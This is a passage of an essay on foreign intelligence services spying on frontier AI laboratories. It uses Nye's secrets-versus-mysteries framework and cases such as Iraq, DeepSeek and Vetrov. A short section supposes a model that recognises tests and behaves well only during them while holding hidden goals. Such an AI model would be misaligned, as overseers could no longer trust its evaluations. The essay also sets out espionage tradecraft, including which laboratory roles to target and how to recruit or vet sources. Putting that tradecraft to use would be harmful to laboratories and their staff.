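# Human sources and cyber espionage as windows into a rival's AI laboratories

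## What a rival would want to know about an AI laboratory

In espionage against AI laboratories, one state secretly collects what companies or institutes in another state know about the AI models they are building. The main targets are the frontier laboratories, the few organisations, mostly in the United States or China, that train the most capable models. Intelligence services took an interest in the field long before there were AI products to sell. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) cites a 1964 CIA study of Soviet "artificial-intelligence", which reported that Soviet researchers used machine learning to judge how serious burns were.

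The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies monitor "foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications". *IAPS Researchers React* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2025) called this critical because DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models drew worldwide attention early that year, seemed to have taken many policymakers by surprise. Some open sources had pointed out the company's significance months before, so better reading would have prevented that surprise without any spying.

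Intelligence about a rival's AI projects also matters for deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage can keep states from bidding for AI dominance, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state can threaten only a project it knows about, and it has to find out early enough to act.

### How laboratories build a frontier model

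Work on a new model starts with research, in which staff test ideas on small models and settle on methods. Managers decide how many chips to give the next large training run and when to start it. This plan is confidential. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that figures on how a laboratory divides its computing power could expose its research strategy and alert competitors to a new run well before the model's release.

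Laboratories also keep algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods that let them train a better model, or the same model for less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science, cites a 2024 estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. A rival that obtained a year's worth of these methods could therefore match a model with between a sixth and a half of the chips it would otherwise need. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a larger advantage, equivalent to ten to a hundred times the computing power, but he was forecasting what American laboratories would accumulate over several years if they kept their methods secret.

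Next the laboratory gathers and cleans its training data and begins pre-training. A model consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The training program gives the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the connections whenever it gets one wrong. The numbers that record the strengths of these connections are the model weights. Pre-training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are stored as a large file, and anyone who copies it and has enough chips can run the model without paying to develop it.

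Pre-training produces only a base model. In post-training, staff refine it using selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. They test the model between rounds of refinement until they are satisfied with the results. Recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting the finished model compute for longer on each question. The size of a training run is therefore a poorer guide to a model's strength than it was a few years ago, and the laboratory's own test results are more useful to an outsider.

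The laboratory uses the model in-house before releasing it, and sometimes instead of releasing it. The model may write code, generate training data or help to build its successor. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Internal use can reveal faults that the tests missed, and managers then have to decide whether to continue. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its staff had seen unwanted behaviour during limited, monitored use of an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. The same model had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

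Some developers let customers use a model over the internet but keep its weights private, while others publish the weights for anyone to download. Once the weights are published, a rival has no need to steal them, but the developer's plans for its next training run stay private, as does any stronger model it hasn't released.

### Training plans, internal capabilities and safety practices

A rival government's questions about a laboratory fall under three headings. The first, training plans, covers what the laboratory is training or intends to train, with how many chips, on what data, by which methods and by what date. A government that learns of a training run at its start has months to respond before any product appears.

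Internal capabilities are what the unreleased models can do. Charnock and colleagues listed facts that laboratories should disclose about the models they use in-house. They had regulators and the public in mind, but an intelligence service could adopt much of the list unchanged. It includes the models' scores on tests of programming and AI research, the share of the laboratory's computing that goes to in-house models, how long those models work without human direction, and how many of their changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The share of computing is revealing because a model performs better when it has more computing to spend on a task, and because a shift of chips towards internal use can be a sign that AI is taking over the research. If that is happening, any estimate of the laboratory's lead will go out of date quickly.

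Safety practices cover how the laboratory tests, monitors and restrains its models, who may use them, how well it guards the weights, what has gone wrong so far and whether it has ever held back as a result. A rival may ask about them out of fear, because a model that escaped its developer's control could do damage in any country. It may also be looking for an advantage, since a laboratory that delays a training run for safety loses time, and a description of its safeguards would help anyone who planned to get around them.

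Mulligan, a RAND researcher who used to recruit spies for the CIA, lists topics that should interest readers of intelligence, including frontier model performance, model security, loss-of-control incidents and novel sources of training data. He also lists chip supply chains, the evasion of export controls and military uses of AI. These concern a country's whole AI effort, so a spy inside one laboratory might know little about them.

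### What products and papers leave out

Even a laboratory's own government knows rather little about what happens inside it, and a foreign government starts with less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies a main gap in the evidence: policymakers and the public know little about how companies build, test and safeguard advanced models, and least about models used only inside the company. California law requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify which facts about internal use they must report.

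In August 2026, for example, Anthropic published a risk report that identified one model only as "Model 2". Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5, the company's top model at the time. According to the article, staff used both models heavily for coding, data generation and long tasks that a model carries out by itself, and Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. The company added that it trains many exploratory versions that it never intends to release.

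The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how far a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. On a general index of ability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of normal progress. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2's ability, because Anthropic had little reason to give an in-house tool a full set of general skills. A rival that judged Anthropic by its products would have missed Model 2 altogether, and one that learned only the index score would have missed the model's usefulness for research, which affects how fast the next model arrives.

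Anthropic volunteered much of this, in Mowshowitz's view, and the information was already a month old when it came out. The company also admitted it was less sure of its assessment than in earlier reports, since its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". To that extent, nobody, including Anthropic, could yet say how strong Model 2 was, so a spy could not have found out.

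By November employees were describing a wider gap. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that staff were arguing over whether to release such models, or even train new ones. These claims deserve some discount because the employees are anonymous and have a cause to press, but anyone can inspect the mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other problems.

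Published papers also leave things out. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview omits passages that the company thought would assist misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026), an outside review of another Anthropic report, describes a confidential supplement that included some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. Few documents would interest a rival more. Sometimes even a model's existence is confidential. The public learned of Mythos in March 2026 because, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible online, apparently including a draft announcement.

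Researchers in the field generally do not expect laboratories to become more open. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research in-house, while 20% expected them to offer such models to the public. The sample is small. One participant thought laboratories would keep their largest models and sell cheaper ones trained on the large models' outputs. A rival could then study the product for months and still have to guess what the larger model was like.

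### People and networks

A state can learn the rest through people or through computers. A human source is a person who passes information to an intelligence service, knowingly or not. The intelligence officer who finds, recruits and manages sources is a case officer. The source is called an agent or asset, though films often use "agent" for the officer. A recruited insider is a source who still works inside the laboratory, while a defector has left the rival's side and tells what he or she knows. People who volunteer are called walk-ins. Mulligan writes that many of the most valuable agents began as walk-ins, but that most walk-ins turn out to be deranged, to be inventing their stories, or to be bait from the other side. Other sources never find out that they were sources, because somebody used elicitation, which means drawing facts out of a person in conversation without saying what they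 are for.

A network intrusion is unauthorised entry into computer systems, here to read or copy what is on them. An intruder can collect plans, messages and test results in bulk and in their writers' own words. Mulligan expects that some things will still be accessible only through human sources, such as the contents of computers with no outside connection, the intentions of leaders, and any "off-switches" that developers conceal from their own AI systems. He is arguing for his former profession, and the disconnected computers are a weaker example than they seem, because Aschenbrenner lists an atomic weapons programme isolated in this way among the systems that attackers have already infiltrated. Leaders' intentions are a stronger example because they are not always written down.

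Whether a service uses human sources or cyber espionage, its officers have to recognise valuable information when they find it. Mulligan worries that a case officer who overheard talk of an important technique would not see its value and so would not report it. He wants all case officers to have basic training in AI.

Counterintelligence means finding, stopping or misleading a rival's spies. One of its basic tools is compartmentation, giving each person access only to what their task requires. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that thousands of people had access to the laboratories' most important secrets, when probably only dozens at any one laboratory needed the details of a given breakthrough. Compartmentation protects methods better than capabilities, because a laboratory can confine a training recipe to a small team but cannot easily keep engineers who work with a model every day from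 noticing how good it is. Mills found more than two dozen people willing to talk about such matters, and a reporter has less to offer them than an intelligence service. Defences against intruders are mainly technical, and RAND grades them from SL1 to SL5 by how strong an attacker they can keep away from the weights.

### Spying to know and spying to copy

A state may spy on an AI laboratory to learn facts such as how large its training run is or whether its new model can do research unaided. A sentence from the right person may be enough, though the information loses value as the laboratory moves on. If the state wants to copy the laboratory's work, it needs the model's weights or a method described in enough detail to use.

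Some of a laboratory's secrets are much easier to copy than others. Stealing a model's weights means getting a very large file out, but Aschenbrenner thought many algorithmic secrets would fit into a short conversation. He compared them to the strategies of trading firms, whose staff could ruin their employer's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour. He also thought the weights of GPT-4 would do little for China without the recipe behind them, whereas a stolen model that could carry out AI research might wipe out an American lead, because the thief could immediately use it to develop the next model. By that reasoning, an in-house model such as Model 2 is more valuable to steal than any model on sale.

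One operation can both reveal how far a rival has got and steal its technology. A thief who runs stolen weights can test the model directly and will learn more about its capabilities than an informant could describe, though the weights do not show what the laboratory intends to train next. An insider who explains a new method only to show how far the laboratory has got also gives the rival the method. A laboratory that discovers an intruder among its research files may be unable to tell what the intruder came for, so it can mistake a government that only wanted to know how it compared for one that was trying to steal technology.

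## Secrets and mysteries: what spying can and cannot settle

Informants and intruders can obtain only what somebody at a laboratory knows or what is stored on its machines. Intelligence analysts have had terms for this limit since the 1990s. Joseph Nye, a political scientist, chaired the National Intelligence Council, which writes the US government's longer-range intelligence estimates. He distinguished secrets from mysteries in *Peering into the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 1994) and again before a commission on the intelligence agencies, in *Testimony of Joseph Nye* (1996). A secret is something a spy can steal, such as the size of the warhead on the SS-20, a Soviet missile. Theft can't resolve a mystery, because the people one would steal from don't know the answer either. Boris Yeltsin, for example, did not know whether he would still be president of Russia in a year.

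Gregory Treverton, who chaired the same council two decades later, draws nearly the same distinction but calls the first kind of question a puzzle. In his foreword to David Moore's *Sensemaking* (2011), he defines puzzles as questions that have a definitive answer in principle, such as how many nuclear missiles the Soviet Union had. Mysteries are "future and contingent". Whether North Korea would agree to give up its nuclear programme was a mystery even to its leader, Kim Jong Il, because it depended on events that had not happened yet.

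A puzzle has a factual answer, such as a number, a place, or a yes or no. For a mystery, an analyst can offer only a best estimate, perhaps with scenarios showing how much it would change if one factor did. In a 2008 RAND study, *Assessing the Tradecraft of Intelligence Analysis*, Treverton and Bryan Gabbard wanted agencies to give probabilities or ranges for such questions and to be franker with officials who press them for a single figure. Nye wanted several agencies to make their estimates separately because each has its own bias. He reckoned that in about eight cases out of ten, State Department analysts are more optimistic and Pentagon analysts more pessimistic.

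There is also some doubt about stolen facts, since a source may lie or be mistaken. A better source can remove that doubt, but no source can remove the doubt about Yeltsin's future.

Treverton later added a third category, complexities, a term he took from the management theorist Dave Snowden. In a complexity, such as his example of terrorist groups, many small actors keep adapting to circumstances and to each other, and they need not repeat any pattern. An analyst who was unsure about Soviet missiles at least knew how states build missiles, but analysts facing a complexity have no such history to reason from. Even a range of probabilities would overstate what they know, so they can only keep revising their interpretation as events occur. In AI, the closer example is what thousands of strangers will do with a model whose weights anyone can download. A contest between a few frontier laboratories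 mostly doesn't fit this category.

### Six questions about a rival laboratory

| Question | Who knows the answer | What a spy could bring back |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips will the next training run use? | The managers who allocate them and some of their engineers | The number |
| How did the unreleased model score on its tests? | The staff who ran the tests and many of their colleagues | The scores |
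| Will the next run produce a model that speeds up AI research? | Nobody before the run, and nobody exactly after it | Forecasts, and later some rough measurements |
| Would the leaders skip safeguards if they fell behind? | Nobody for certain, including the leaders | Policies, private remarks, what they did last time |
| Does the model have hidden goals? | Nobody | Test results and the staff's suspicions |
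| When will the laboratory cross a given threshold, such as automating its own research? | Nobody | The internal timetable |

Only the first two are secrets in Nye's sense, and the first becomes outdated quickly. Treverton wrote in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles* (2007) that puzzles are relatively stable, so a piece missing one day is usually still valuable the next. He had missiles in mind, and a count of Soviet missiles was still a fair guide a year later, but managers at an AI laboratory can reassign their chips in an afternoon.

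The answer to the question about thresholds depends on how far the laboratory has come, which is largely a secret, and how fast it will progress from there, which is a mystery. Treverton and Gabbard list one such judgement from the late 1940s, when US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union was five to ten years from a nuclear weapon. The Soviets tested one the following year. A good source inside the Soviet programme could have corrected most of that error, because the scientists there knew how close they were to testing a design they expected to work. Staff at an AI laboratory know less about what is coming, because they often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it.

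### What a laboratory does not know about its own model

Developers train a model by rewarding good answers, not by writing goals into it, and many different sets of aims could produce those answers. Staff can watch how the model behaves, question it and try to interpret its internal workings, but a model that had learned to recognise tests might behave well only during them. Good test results are therefore weak evidence that the model has no hidden problems.

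Whether a model has hidden goals is, at least arguably, a fact about the present, so Treverton would have to class it as a puzzle. Nye's definition makes it a mystery, because there is nobody to steal the answer from. Nye's test is the better guide for someone deciding where to send spies. Treverton's does reflect that research could settle the question, as it could never have settled Yeltsin's future. A rival that stole the weights could study the model, but it would need the same science of testing that the laboratory lacks. A government worried about hidden goals might learn more by improving that science on its own models than by recruiting someone abroad.

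Laboratories are also unsure how much their models help them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that the model card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's published description of the model, gave reported speed-ups ranging from 30% to 700%. The commenter also noted that nearly all such figures are people's own impressions, which proved unreliable in the only study the commenter knew of that had timed the work. An agent in the right office could hear 30% or 700% from a colleague and report it in good faith. Anthropic's doubts about its own tests of Model 2 suggest that the problem has got worse as the models have improved.

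Predicting what the next training run will produce is even harder. Developers can extrapolate from small models to estimate how well a larger one will predict text. They are much less able to foresee which practical abilities will come with that improvement, including the ability to do research, which a rival would care about most.

### How far insiders' forecasts have missed

A spy can't find out what a rival laboratory will achieve, but may be able to steal its forecasts. How useful those would be depends on how well insiders predict. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated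 it, and not by much, since what they expected within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

The website AI Forecast Ledger judges the same group more harshly in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By August 2026 it had settled five predictions and counted four as misses. Three of the misses were about 2025: Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI on AI agents joining the workforce. The sample is tiny, and the site drew it from the loudest claims it could find. It also grades on the stated date, so a prediction that comes true eight months late still counts as a miss. Todd's rule of thumb is more useful to an intelligence analyst because it gives the usual size and direction of the error.

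Forecasts for a single year have been reasonably accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median forecasts in a survey with the results. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 12.6 points too low on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. The errors grew over a longer period. In March 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026. Models passed that before the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026.

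Even grading a forecast can be awkward. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress co-written by a former OpenAI researcher. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the scenario against the length of coding task that models can complete with 80% reliability. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory in the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the graph it had originally shared, which contained an error. The scenario came close on OpenAI's revenue, predicting $18 billion a year against an actual figure of about $20 billion.

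A laboratory's internal timetable would thus be worth having, and would probably be better than anything a government's own forecasters could produce. It might also be more candid than what chief executives tell the public, including their investors. But if it were no more accurate than the public forecasts, a threshold it placed six months away could arrive a year later than that, and a government would have to plan for the whole range. Treverton (2021) drew a similar limit from his time at the council, writing in *Global Trends* that hardly any of intelligence agencies' secret information is much help beyond a year or so.

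### Iraq in 2003

US agencies and the British government were both wrong about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, though the question looked like a straightforward secret. The weapons existed or they didn't, and Saddam Hussein, the country's ruler, was in a position to know. The US agencies concluded in October 2002 that they existed. RUSI's *Intelligence and the Iraqi Threat* recounts that the British government went to war believing that intelligence had shown the same thing.

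Whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was a secret that spies could in principle have learned, but it had none, and an absence is hard to confirm. If a source had reported that there were no weapons, analysts could have assumed he simply hadn't been told about them. A source who described weapons gave analysts specific claims to report, but one such source, known as Curveball, was making his up. The agencies had also underestimated Iraq before. Treverton and Gabbard's list of past lapses records that in 1991 inspectors found an Iraqi nuclear programme much larger than the CIA had estimated, which probably made analysts less willing to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that there were no weapons.

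Treverton thinks the agencies should have treated the question as a mystery. They might then have spent less effort on technical details and more on what Saddam was thinking, and asked whether he feared his neighbours more than he feared the United States. If he did, he could have had a reason to boast of weapons he did not have. The presidential commission that investigated the failure gives this view some support, because it blamed analysts for being "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions".

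I would not be surprised by such a question at a seminar, but I am not sure it would have produced the right answer in 2002. Treverton himself says only that it "might" have.

The extra question would more likely have lowered the analysts' confidence than reversed their verdict, but lower confidence would have been an improvement. The Senate's intelligence committee found that most of the estimate's main judgments overstated the underlying reports or lacked support in them. Ron Manley, a former weapons inspector in Iraq, concluded from Lord Butler's official review of the British intelligence that assessments rest on a balance of probabilities and that it is dangerous for readers to ignore the caveats. Even when a question has a definite answer, an agency may only be able to estimate it.

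Stolen information also could not have shown what would happen in Iraq after the invasion toppled Saddam. In a 2007 New Yorker article, excerpted on the website Farnam Street, the journalist Malcolm Gladwell called this a mystery, a question that required judgment more than information.

A government that suspects a rival of hiding a crash programme to build superhuman AI could make the same mistake. If there is no such programme, the government's spies will find nothing, and officials already convinced that it exists can attribute this to good compartmentation. A state that has threatened sabotage could then carry it out because of this mistaken belief.

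### DeepSeek in January 2025

The evidence about DeepSeek was in plain view. The company released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), R1 cost considerably less than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure, and DeepSeek attributed part of this to better algorithms. The article quotes The Cipher Brief, a publication on intelligence, which reported that senior policymakers from the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised". It took this as a sign that the intelligence agencies had not looked far enough into the company to warn them.

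Much of the method was already public. In February 2024 DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning algorithm that it later used to train R1. In November it let the public try a preview of its reasoning model. In late December it released V3, the base model for R1, with a technical report that gave the number of chips and the computing time. The rest of the training recipe, the final test scores and the release date were still secret in early January. A source inside the company might have supplied those a few weeks before DeepSeek published most of them.

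Nye had warned about this kind of failure. He compared secret reports to a few fine pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, and open sources to the picture on the box that shows where they go. He thought the right mixture depended on the subject, and might be 90% clandestine for North Korea but 90% open for the environment. DeepSeek in 2024 was much closer to the environment example, which an intelligence service that thinks of China mainly as a closed country could easily overlook.

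Analysts may have noticed the company even though the officials were surprised. When Nye worked at the Pentagon, his morning intelligence book opened with a two-page summary that took five minutes to read, and some mornings he struggled to find the time. A warning about a little-known Chinese company could have gone unread further back in a book like that.

### When a mystery becomes a secret

Not everyone accepts that secrets and mysteries are so different. Small Wars Journal's *The Politics of Intelligence* defines mysteries as "the secrets that might never be known", which makes a mystery a very hard secret. A rival's intentions fit this description rather well. There is nothing to steal until a laboratory's leaders decide what to do about a safeguard, but once they have agreed to drop a safety test to meet a release date, several people know and there may be minutes of the meeting.

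The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows what can happen when analysts miss that a mystery has become a secret. In an estimate that September, US intelligence analysts judged the Soviet Union unlikely to place nuclear missiles in Cuba. They reasoned from how Soviet leaders usually behaved, which is a sensible way to approach a mystery. But Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had decided months earlier to send the missiles, so the question was already a secret. John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed with the estimate and ordered more surveillance flights, which soon found the missiles. Treverton's advice about Iraq, to think harder about the leader's mind, would have been wrong here if following it had prevented those flights.

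Treverton himself blurs the distinction between secrets and mysteries. In Smithsonian magazine, he describes the plan for the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a mystery until the hijackers boarded their aircraft, because the clues were buried among too many other threats. But the plotters knew the plan, so by Nye's test it was a secret all along, and a source among them could have revealed it.

A rival's intentions also depend on what other people do. Treverton says the threat from terrorists "depends on us", since they look for gaps in their target's defences. A laboratory's leaders are likewise more tempted to skip precautions if they believe a competitor is about to overtake them. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A spy who copied every file in the company could not have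 learned whether it would do so, because that depended partly on its competitors. A government trying to find out whether a foreign laboratory will take risks may be influencing that decision through its own announcements and export controls.

The objection is right that neither label is permanent, so an intelligence service has to keep asking whether anyone on the other side knows the answer to each question yet. Leaders can settle their intentions in a single meeting, and a source close to them is most valuable between that meeting and the moment when its effects become public. The objection is much weaker for questions about the model itself. Nobody decides whether a model has hidden goals or whether a training run will produce a capable researcher, so a laboratory has to run the experiment before there is a result to steal.

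## What insiders, defectors and researcher contacts can reveal

Few people attend a meeting like that, and an intelligence service can seldom choose which of them will talk. How much a source knows, how long that knowledge stays current and how far anyone can check it depend a good deal on how that person became a source.

### Five kinds of human source

A recruited insider still works at the laboratory, so they can report current test results and later answer the case officer's follow-up questions. This access lasts until the insider changes jobs, loses heart or gets caught, which may take weeks or years. Steady reporting is also fairly easy to check. If the insider says that a large training run will begin in March, other signs of it should appear within months.

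Case officers traditionally sort sources' motives into money, ideology, compromise and ego. Mulligan adds that many potential sources in AI are conflicted about what they are building. He thinks an appeal to help the West beat China would not persuade some of them, because they worry more about AI destroying humanity. They will want to hear that only the United States can make sure developers are careful. A Chinese officer could tell a worried researcher in San Francisco the same thing about China.

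Volunteers approach the service first, as the Soviet colonel Oleg Penkovsky did before he spied for Britain and the United States. Their knowledge is then as fresh as any other insider's, and their access lasts as long. But the service hasn't had months to study them beforehand, so its officers have to establish whether they work where they claim to and whether somebody in that job could have seen what they describe.

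Defectors know a great deal about their organisation but learn almost nothing about it after they leave. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer, reported to British intelligence as an insider for years before he defected, escaping to Britain in 1985. Once out, a defector can talk at length and in safety. One from an AI laboratory might give a figure for its chips that was wrong within a month, but his account of how its managers treat bad news could stay accurate for years.

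Interrogators can check a defector's story against the documents he brings, other defectors' accounts and sometimes the reaction of the government he left. Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's military industries, defected in August 1995. UN inspectors had already confronted Iraq over imports of bacterial growth medium far beyond any civilian need. After he left, Iraq admitted making biological agents in bulk and released a large cache of documents, presumably because it expected him to talk.

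An unwitting contact does not know he is a source. He may be an engineer who enjoys discussing his work with a friendly consultant, and he may know as much as any recruited insider. But the officer can't ask him for a document or press him on a detail without arousing suspicion, and the information stops when the acquaintance ends. He has no reason to invent intelligence, but he may boast or repeat office gossip as fact, and the officer can check his claims only against other sources.

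A double agent pretends to work for one service while working for another. In May 1987 the KGB sent one of its officers, Aleksandr Zhomov, to the CIA's Moscow station as an apparent volunteer, to protect Aldrich Ames, its own spy inside the CIA. The CIA accepted him, and he became an important channel for Soviet deception, according to *Article Exemplar 1 from Studies Writers Guide 2025* (2025), a CIA publication. The service a double agent really works for decides what he can reveal, and it maintains his access only while he is useful. Some of what he reveals has to be true to make the rest believable, so a record of accurate reports is weaker evidence of his loyalty than it seems. A better test is to ask for information that his real service would be seriously harmed by giving up. Even this test can mislead in AI, because a laboratory could let a double agent deliver a genuine training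 method that its researchers had just replaced with a better one.

### Who in a laboratory knows what

In a typical frontier laboratory, the three kinds of information that a rival wants lie with different people:

| Role | Training plans | Internal capabilities | Safety practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure engineer | Number of chips, start dates, breakdowns | How much computing the in-house models use | Who can reach the weights |
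| Training researcher | Methods, data, results of small trial runs | A working sense of the model from daily use | Problems that turned up during training |
| Safety evaluator | When the next model is due for testing | Test scores, including unwelcome ones | How long the tests ran, what the warnings were and who received them |
| Executive | Budget, timetable and purpose | Summaries | Which warnings the leaders overruled, and why |
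| Assistant | Diaries, travel, draft minutes | Little | Who met whom before a decision |

An infrastructure engineer could report that 100,000 chips will be busy from June without knowing what the run is meant to achieve. The executive knows the run's purpose but may have only a one-page summary of the model's test results. The assistant is probably the easiest of the five to overlook. He or she couldn't explain a training method, but would know that the board had called an extra meeting for Thursday and that the head of safety wasn't invited.

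Pay affects whom an intelligence service can recruit. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, reportedly hired the DeepSeek researcher Guo Daya for a package that could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year (Wang, 2026, *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*). A service would struggle to use money to tempt someone paid that much. It might do better with an assistant who has debts, or with a researcher who is frightened of what the laboratory is doing.

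Human sources matter more for learning about safety practices than for the other two subjects. A laboratory's files would show its safety policy, the test results and who approved the model. They might also show that the tests took nine days, but they are less likely to show that the evaluators had asked for six weeks and that a manager cut the time after a competitor announced a new model. Some of this will be in staff messages, but people who expect lawyers to read their messages tend to have such arguments face to face. It is even harder to tell from documents whether anyone heeded a warning, since a manager can acknowledge and file it without changing anything.

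The witnesses have their own bias. An evaluator who lost an argument is likely to think that nobody listened, even though the leaders may have listened and had a decent reason to disagree. A government that wants to know whether a rival is reckless therefore needs more than one account, preferably including one from someone who won the argument. It should also ask about particular episodes, with dates, rather than about the laboratory's "culture", because every employee has an opinion about that.

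### The arithmetic of compartmentation

Laboratories can make all of this harder by telling fewer people. Suppose that each person on a project has a probability *p* of becoming a source in a given year, independently of everyone else. A project of *n* people then gets through the year without a source with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one source is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 0.5%, a figure chosen only for illustration because nobody has published a real one, a project of 200 people has about a 63% chance of having at least one source (1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63). A project of 20 has about a 10% chance. By Aschenbrenner's account, thousands of people could reach the most important secrets in 2024. With that many people, at least one source would be almost certain.

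The chance that a small project contains at least one source also grows with time. If the same 20 people keep the secret for five years, it rises to 39%. That figure holds only if the 20 include everyone with access, such as the system administrator who runs the project's file server, the executives who read its reports and the assistants who print them.

People in one laboratory have common reasons to turn, so the assumption of independence is unrealistic. A bitter dispute over safety or a round of dismissals affects many of them at once, and one source may recruit a colleague. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody would talk, but that in the tenth, after some scandal, each person has a 5% chance of becoming a source. The average for each person is still 0.5% a year. The yearly chance of at least one source in a project of 200 falls from 63% to about 10%, but in the bad year the project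 should expect ten of them. Compartmentation also reduces the risk much less in this case. Cutting the project from 200 people to 20 lowers the yearly chance only from 10% to about 6%.

The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally at risk, but a rival's case officers would target some people more than others. If they learned which 20 people knew the secret, they could concentrate on those 20 all the effort they would otherwise have spread over 200. If that raised each person's risk tenfold, to 5% a year, the chance of at least one source would be 64%, no better than for the large project. So the laboratory has to hide the list of names as well as the secret, which is difficult in a field where researchers follow one another's careers closely. Compartmentation still limits what any one source can give away, however likely recruitment is.

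### Vladimir Vetrov and the Soviet shopping list

Colonel Vladimir Vetrov was one of the most productive technology spies of the Cold War. In 1970 the KGB set up Directorate T to collect Western science and technology, with an operating arm, Line X, whose officers worked abroad. Vetrov, a 53-year-old engineer, evaluated what they brought home. He volunteered to spy for French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell.

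The French already knew something about Vetrov. Oleson (2024) writes that while Vetrov was in Paris, a Frenchman connected with France's counterespionage service helped him hide an incident from Soviet officials there.

Gus Weiss, who later served on the National Security Council staff, was one of a few American officials who had suspected a Soviet collection programme since the early 1970s. He writes in *Duping the Soviets* that they had only anecdotes, and that the people who set intelligence priorities kept replying that there was "no evidence" of a grand design. In July 1981 President Mitterrand of France told President Reagan about Vetrov, who supplied some 4,000 KGB documents in all. The documents identified more than 200 Line X officers stationed in the West and provided over 100 leads to the people these officers had recruited. They also showed that Line X had met between two-thirds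 and three-quarters of its collection targets, in fields such as radar, computers, machine tools and semiconductors.

The unmet targets were just as useful, because they showed what Soviet industry could not make. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* calls this the first accurate picture NATO strategists had of what the Soviets lacked. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to CIA director William Casey that the United States supply some of the missing items, altered to pass inspection and fail later. According to Weiss, doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines on a gas pipeline. The CIA also warned NATO governments, which expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources.

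Weiss proposed the deception himself, so his judgement that it was a great success deserves some caution. The exposure of Line X in Europe is a better-established result.

Vetrov's access lasted only about a year. Early in 1982 he stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death in a Moscow park and wounded a woman. The Soviet authorities arrested him for the attack, discovered his espionage during the investigation, and executed him. By then the CIA had enough information to act on. In 1985 Mitterrand came to believe, wrongly, that the CIA had planted Vetrov to test whether France would share the material, and he dismissed the head of the French service.

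A present-day Vetrov in the MSS might tell the United States more about Chinese AI than an engineer at any one company could. If Chinese officers were ordered to find out how an American laboratory keeps a very large training run from failing, Chinese laboratories probably had trouble with this themselves. That inference could be wrong, since a service may ask for things its own laboratories already have, to check their work or to be thorough. It would also go out of date much sooner than one drawn in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union trailed Western computing by more than a decade.

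### Curveball, a fabricator whom analysts believed

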